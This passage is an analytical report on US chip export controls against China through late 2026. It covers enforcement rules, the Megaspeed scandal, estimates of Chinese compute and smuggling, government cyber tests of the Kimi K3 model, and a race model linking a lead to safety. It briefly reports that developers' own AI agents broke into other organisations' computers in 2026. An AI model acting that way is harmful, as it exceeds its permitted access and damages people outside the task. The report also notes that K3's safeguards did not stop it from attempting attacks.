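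### May 2026: Chinese companies abroad

The January rule did not ease sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, but exporters were unsure whether those sales needed a licence. The 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful category of chips had become part of the diffusion rule, which BIS was not enforcing. A supplier in Singapore could reasonably have concluded that it no longer needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

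BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, rejects this reading. BIS argued that the requirement predated the diffusion rule and therefore still applied. It presented this as a clarification, but had left the matter in doubt for a year. It also told data-centre operators acting in good faith that they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

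The guidance did not restrict renting chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to have H100s delivered to its own building in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean company with a building there. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, was one company that rented out chips in this way. It provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. US officials also suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips into China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

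In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who had led the company. But Commerce had still not restricted exports to Megaspeed when the story became a scandal in November 2026.

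Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence. He has said that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump phoned him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

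The affair set members of the cabinet against each other in public. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, which he called very good. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, but he had set the trade policy himself, and his remark implies that enforcement of the chip rules sometimes gave way to the truce with Beijing.

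### November 2026: rented computing power

BIS issued its remote access rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the department was finishing the rule and that it could help answer critics. Members of Congress had been asking for something similar since 2025.

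According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS did not explain the arrangement. The most likely explanation is that the White House no longer wanted Commerce in charge of the subject, since Bessent had just criticised Commerce for moving slowly.

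The press release also refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips". The administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its general term for AI, and in October the State Department had ordered its use in all official communications. The wording is therefore no evidence that officials had begun to worry about superintelligence.

The new control applies to chips that a supplier knows will go to a data centre giving "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The supplier then needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. BIS set the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million:

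12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s or H200s

The threshold is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's B200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which has a TPP of about 32 million, so the same cluster rented to DeepSeek by a foreign data centre would be well over the threshold. A smaller cluster could do the same work more slowly. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 H800s could supply in about five months.

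Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings if the buildings work as one. Suppose a company in Malaysia has three sites, each renting chips with a total TPP of 5 million to Chinese customers. If the sites share work and data over a network, they count as "linked data centers" with a combined TPP of 15 million, and the company's suppliers need a licence. If the sites aren't linked, each is counted separately and falls below the threshold. Developers can use this gap for inference, which is easy to divide among unconnected sites, but much less for training.

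Morrison Foerster notes that the control also applies after chips are delivered. An operator that first uses the chips to serve European customers may need a licence to switch them to Chinese customers later. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS used that threat to work around its old position on cloud computing. It still did not treat renting out a chip as an export, but it controlled the supply of chips to the companies that rent them out, which need new chips every year or two. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether past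 rentals were legal, so operators may challenge it.

The rule exempts recommendation systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online. Chinese shopping and social media companies use large numbers of chips to run these systems. The same chips can train language models, so the exemption depends on someone checking how companies use them.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

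The November rule did not change the H200 policy. A Chinese company that could no longer easily rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia could still ask for a licence to install them in Shanghai. The difference has some commercial logic, because the Shanghai sale counts towards the cap and earns the US government 25%, but it makes little sense as a way to limit what Chinese developers can train. American officials can at least visit Malaysia and cut off suppliers there, whereas chips in Shanghai are beyond their reach.

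### What Congress did

Congress had been trying to take some of these decisions away from the president since 2025.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to the use of controlled chips over a network | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill, then dropped from the final text |
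| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and set conditions for lesser ones | Leaders agreed to put it in the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location | Same |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment | Same |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, and American Compass records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0. Getting a final law past the White House and the chip companies was harder, so sponsors attached the bills to the annual defence bill, the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

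The GAIN AI Act took that route in 2025 and failed after Nvidia lobbied against it and the White House opposed it. In July 2026 the other three bills in the table that concern chips and chipmaking went into the Senate's version of the next defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* 2026, republished by Senator Banks's office). The White House opposed them in August, according to Semafor. In September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to have the provisions removed or softened (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Xi met Trump that month, and Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump not to trade away chip controls (Roll Call 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

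The AI OVERWATCH Act would change less than its supporters suggest. BIS already refused almost all sales of Blackwell chips to China. The Act would stop a president from reversing that policy in a trade deal, as Trump had done with the H20 and H200. It would still allow H200 sales that did not help China's military or reduce the supply for American buyers. At least one version of the Chip Security Act would work more slowly. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have the government first study which verification methods work reliably.

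In late November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in an interview on his return from Asia with Trump that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). By then Congress had released information on the Nvidia and AMD sales that Commerce had approved (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes the approved sales to Chinese companies as huge and adds that Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms.

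Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and listed new measures, including a chief compliance officer and software to help detect smuggled chips. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

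The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire 2026) reports that he backed the chip bills for the first time that day. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) says his was the last approval House and Senate leaders needed to include them in the defense bill. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text, and H200 sales remained subject to case-by-case review. The committee had also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

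## How much computing power did the controls deny to Chinese developers?

By early 2026, Chinese developers had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, counting everything they had bought, made, smuggled or rented. Without the controls, the same money might have bought them about twice as much. The controls reduced their hardware more than their models' capabilities. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six to 18 months, and by a rough calculation the controls account for two to five months of that gap.

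### China's share of the world's AI compute

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100. Even in this common unit, estimates of China's share range from 5% to 14%, mostly because analysts count different things.

*Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner instead of location and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That share was falling, and the estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

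The highest figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

| How Chinese developers got the compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
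| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated it from the compute China's models need for training and serving users, and got nearly the same number. These two rough estimates could agree by luck, but a reader of the article found a third figure in a Chinese government speech, where officials put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If they were counting 16-bit operations, that equals 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

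Chinese companies bought almost 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 halt. These chips are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory speed, so until 2025 the controls mainly denied China computing power for training.

### What limits Huawei

Huawei made nearly four-fifths of the domestic compute in the table. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider, with Huawei at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

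High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 control took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. BIS had restricted the chips themselves 26 months earlier, and that delay probably did more for Huawei's output than any smuggler. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It breaks down the year's 1.5 million chips by their memory:

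- 750,000 use slower memory of a more ordinary kind.
- 430,000 use the stockpile, or HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is a further problem. A flaw anywhere on a piece of silicon can ruin it, so large pieces fail more often than small ones. If a factory left an average of 0.2 randomly scattered flaws per square centimetre, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre pieces would have no flaws, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre pieces. Huawei moved from the larger size to the smaller between the Ascend 910C and the 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. Many of the 910C's pieces reportedly came from TSMC, but Huawei now depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which can't buy the best lithography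 machines and packs about half as many transistors into each square millimetre.

A teardown of the 910C also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. So the 904,000 H100-equivalents "made by Chinese companies" depended a good deal on foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or that suppliers should not have sold it.

Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together, 384 in its current system and up to 8,192 in the next. This might work for some tasks, but Huawei has not published the network measurements outsiders would need to judge it. Its software is also immature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips.

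The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion about the gap, even with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. It estimates that if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia.

The size of each country's largest clusters may matter more than its national total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. It expected China to manage this as American clusters grew to several hundred thousand chips. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one large Chinese site, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, holds only 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. Chinese companies may have bigger clusters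 abroad.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates them in two ways and blends the results.

Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that chips totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains or went missing. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false or exaggerated claims, then scales it up for undetected cases. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. This assumption is close to a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

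The resale estimate starts with the black market inside China, where reporters found dozens of dealers. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for each dealer's annual sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips). It then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and gets 700,000. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggling would have supplied most of the AI compute inside China.

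Two cases make up almost 90% of the public allegations. Prosecutors say that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. They say in the indictment that most of the servers went to China, but explicitly place only $510 million worth there. News of the case led ChinaTalk's analyst to raise his median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

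Megaspeed, the Singaporean company in the Jensen Huang scandal, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspectors catalogued equipment containing only about 86,000. The missing 50,000, mostly newer Blackwell chips, would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department unsealed a case concerning at least $160 million worth of chips that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its partners exported or tried to export. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from Hao Global as having reached China, about 0.3% of its median estimate of the total smuggled there.

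Trade records support claims of a large flow of restricted chips into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes, as part of much larger contracts. The chips cost about $30,000 each, which doesn't suggest that these buyers paid a large premium to get around the controls.

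### Rented compute

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the estimate its analyst trusts least. He added up the projects he knew of and multiplied the sum to allow for those he had missed. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. He asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that, as of May 2026, there was no limit on how many chips a Chinese customer could rent, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

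The time data takes to travel between China and Southeast Asia seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle to large training runs on these chips, though a ChinaTalk article suggests it is. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same building, and the engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and read results. China's limits on exporting user data are probably a bigger obstacle, as a commenter on the article pointed out.

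For three years, the controls affected where Chinese companies used the best chips more than whether they could use them. BIS did not restrict their use of these chips outside China until its November 2026 rule, which came too late to affect any of these estimates.

### What Chinese developers say

The most detailed account of the shortage comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who spoke to investors for about four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

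In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek has the equivalent of 20,000 H-class Nvidia chips and is trying to catch up with the Americans with a twentieth of their compute. In the version summarised by 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he says the company is 12 to 18 months behind. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that he puts China as a whole six to 18 months behind and attributes the gap to a lack of compute, not of talent. Liang also says that the software for Chinese chips is fine and that production capacity is the bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with the failed R2 run.

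Liang was raising money at the time, so he had a reason to present DeepSeek's problem as one that investors could solve. But he had made the same complaint in 2024, when he was not looking for investors. He told an interviewer that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been.

Other developers describe the same shortage. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, told Reddit users in November 2025 that it trained on H800s and that American laboratories had more and better chips.

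Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked Liang's technical statements, including the claim that four Huawei chips do the work of one of Nvidia's best. Cunningham finds this about right for running models but puts the ratio at eight or ten to one for training. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. The delivery company Meituan, though, says it trained a large model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, and Cunningham considers this plausible. The model is competent but well behind the leaders.

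### Kimi K3, tested by two governments

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and British and American government evaluators tested its hacking skills within a week. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

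The other test simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June 2026) | Best closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
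| Complete attacks | 1 in 10 | – | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The GLM-5.2 result for code execution comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

K3 scores very poorly on some tests and respectably on others. A model that is somewhat worse at every step of a long task will fail to finish it much more often, so the gap looks widest on tests that require a complete result. It almost disappears on tests of everyday usefulness. *US vs China*, a website that compiles such comparisons, puts the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in early 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer.

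The comparison is limited because the evaluators ran only a few tests on K3 and the simulated network had no one defending it. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with those models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

K3 was still a big step for a Chinese developer. Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking eight months earlier, and CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute had seen the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrink during 2026, before it tested K3.

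### Why a twentieth of the compute does not mean a twentieth of the capability

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known demonstration that engineers can save a lot of compute. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for the largest Llama 3.1 model five months earlier, and V3 did better on most benchmarks. The low cost that alarmed investors, about $5.6 million, covered only the final training run. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally for a year because of BIS's mistake with the link test. V3 is therefore poor evidence about what happens to a developer that can't buy good chips, though many people concluded from it that the controls had failed.

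Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability every year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the reduction at about six times a year. For developers catching up with a level that someone else has already reached, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times. If a follower's compute stays flat and it learns the new methods as they appear, its delay is:

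delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Delay with a twentieth of the leader's compute | Delay with half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 20 months | 5 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 3 months |
| 60 times | 9 months | 2 months |

Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months for DeepSeek falls within the middle column. The formula is crude and probably understates the delay for small developers, because some improvements work only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* cites the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, as a method whose advantage grows with compute. Still, the formula shows why a very large shortage of compute can produce a fairly short delay.

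Distillation shortens the delay further, because it passes on some of the benefit of the compute that went into the stronger model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because American companies block most requests for working exploits, which leaves little to copy. The government evaluators did not test the idea.

Evidence from the American side supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used for the company's 2026 models, most of which stayed under 10^26 operations. According to Anthropic staff cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post notes that the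 strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would complete 10^26 operations in just under five months. If Liang's count is right, DeepSeek already has the hardware to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models, so a shortage of computing power for the final training run can't be the only thing holding it back.

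### What the missing compute would have bought

Much of the compute in AI development goes into experiments. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may be a fifth or less of the total, because a developer first has to test designs and data on many smaller models. Researchers also find better algorithms by trying ideas, most of which fail. Kaplan, who emphasizes algorithms, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

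Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A laboratory with equally good researchers and a twentieth of the compute would make progress at 20^−0.45, or about 26%, of the leader's speed. It could avoid falling further behind only by using the leader's discoveries. This makes the AI industry's published research and open competition very valuable to Chinese developers, and it suggests that the gap would widen if American laboratories kept their secrets better.

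Compute also limits how many people can use a model. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process three to five trillion tokens a day with its larger V4 model, while demand is three to ten trillion. Chips used to serve customers are not available for research, a problem Lin complained about at Alibaba. The same shortage would limit how many AI agents a Chinese developer could run at once, for research or anything else.

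### Without the controls

How much computing power China would have had without controls depends on how much its companies wanted to spend. They paid nearly $18 billion for H20s, which gave them about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $30,000 each, the same money would have bought 600,000 H100s, or 2.7 times as much compute. Domestic chips have a similar disadvantage in compute per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950, although the two are level on memory speed per dollar.

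Tripling the compute from H20-class and Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's table adds about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Smugglers charge one and a half to two times the normal price, so the money spent on smuggled chips would have bought roughly another 300,000 on the open market. With rented chips and purchases from before the October 2023 rule unchanged, China would have had about 5.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million. Going by the table above, half the compute delays a follower by two to five months.

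This calculation could be too high or too low. Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips, and SMIC might have made better chips if it could have bought the best machines. But some of the rented compute exists only because companies could not install the same chips in China.

Even 5.5 million H100-equivalents is well short of the roughly 14 million in the United States. The controls account for a factor of about two in the roughly fivefold gap between the countries, and money and everything else account for a factor of about two and a half. *US vs China* puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Those figures exaggerate the difference, because they leave out much of what the Chinese state and large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own funds. But China's six leading AI firms earn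 only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do from AI, so they have less to spend on chips. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) puts DeepSeek's first outside funding at over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), which would pay for roughly one more data centre like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia.

Beijing is also responsible for some of the recent shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, while H200s ordered under the January 2026 US policy may be used only inside China. A company that obeyed both governments could hardly use an H200. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, and analysts at the investment firm Bernstein expect that share to fall to about 8%.

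The controls will probably deny Chinese developers more computing power over time if both governments keep their policies, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out while Nvidia's output is climbing. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 production would be about 590,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 2.3 million H100s. That is two and a half times the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make that year. At $40,000 each, the Nvidia chips would cost about $24 billion. Chinese companies spent three-quarters of that amount on H20s in little more than a year.

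## Did a larger American lead make AI development safer?

There is little sign that American developers took more care because China was behind. The clearest slowdowns came in 2026, after the developers' own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and their strongest competition came mostly from each other. The controls probably did more to limit misuse, by delaying the release of downloadable Chinese models with a given dangerous capability.

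### The argument for a lead

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that a larger American lead could leave time for safety work. If the United States and China are evenly matched, he said, it makes sense for both to keep pushing forward, and anyone who proposes a safety law in Washington is told that China will jump ahead. He thought that objection was "absolutely correct". He argued that the United States could widen its lead by speeding up, but that this would leave it less time to be careful, whereas export controls widen the lead by slowing China. With a two-year lead, he said, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He added that the plan might prove futile.

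Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumed the US government would want to use its lead this way. They see little evidence that the Trump administration wants to.

In Amodei's example, the leader uses a quarter of its lead for safety work. The controls account for very roughly two to five months of China's delay, and a quarter of that would be two to five weeks. A developer could use more, and the delay from the controls will grow if the gap in computing power does. Still, at that rate the controls had added very little time for safety work by 2026.

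### What would have to be true

One claimed benefit of the controls is that they keep the number of frontier developers small. This reduces risk if each developer adds another chance of a fatal mistake or makes the others hurry, and both are plausible. Rendall and colleagues point out that when several developers can build a dangerous system, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. But the controls delayed Chinese developers without removing them. In 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company that could build a frontier or near-frontier model. Moonshot has since come close to the frontier.

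The controls may also delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, which could give other people time to prepare even if the leading laboratories take no extra care. If an American model can find flaws in banking software a year before an open-weight model can, banks have a year to fix them. In the meantime, security must be good enough to keep attackers from getting the American model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or copy research secrets overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that the laboratories were not on course to keep out a determined state.

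The remaining benefit is slack, the time a leader can spend on being careful without losing its lead. Slack reduces risk only if the leader knows it is ahead, wants to use the time, and has something useful to do with it. Amodei has questioned whether the last condition held in the early years of the controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. If he is right, the lead did little for safety research in 2023 and mattered only if it lasted until researchers could use it. That fits his June 2026 essay, which lists chip controls among the policies that "preserve optionality" and says that such policies are not enough.

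A lead seems to help more against misuse than against loss of control. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare possible futures, including one in which the US government races to build advanced AI and dominate its development. They rate the risk of misuse in that future as low, because one careful owner could restrict access to the technology, but they rate the risks of loss of control and war as high. These ratings are judgments, and both writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. A government project would also go much further than chip controls. But the distinction between misuse and loss of control is sound, because restricting who can use a model does not make the model obey its owner.

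### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a team's lead relates to its caution. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

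A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures how much the team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by *D*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower has two options:

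- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can try to win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is enough to make up the gap. It then expects about *s* − *D*.

The follower gains nothing by competing as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know each other's capabilities.

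| Case | Lead *D* | Hostility *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Larger lead, same hostility | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Larger lead, more hostility | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |

If hostility stays the same, a 50% larger lead cuts the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%. If hostility also rises to 0.9, the chance of disaster increases to 50%, leaving everyone worse off than with the smaller lead. The two effects cancel out when hostility rises to 0.75, which is 50% above its starting level. In general, the leader becomes safer only if its lead grows by a larger percentage than hostility does.

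This formula uses the follower's hostility because the follower decides whether to gamble. For chip controls, that means how much China minds an American victory. A policy that widens the gap can therefore defeat its own purpose if it makes the follower much more afraid of losing.

The model also supports keeping the number of teams small, at least when everyone knows who is ahead. With more teams, the top two are usually closer in capability, so the leader has less room to be cautious. If capabilities are spread randomly between 0 and 0.5 and hostility is 1, the average chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. The direction of this effect is reasonable, though the percentages mean nothing outside the model. The effect can reverse if each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there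 are many teams.

### What the model leaves out

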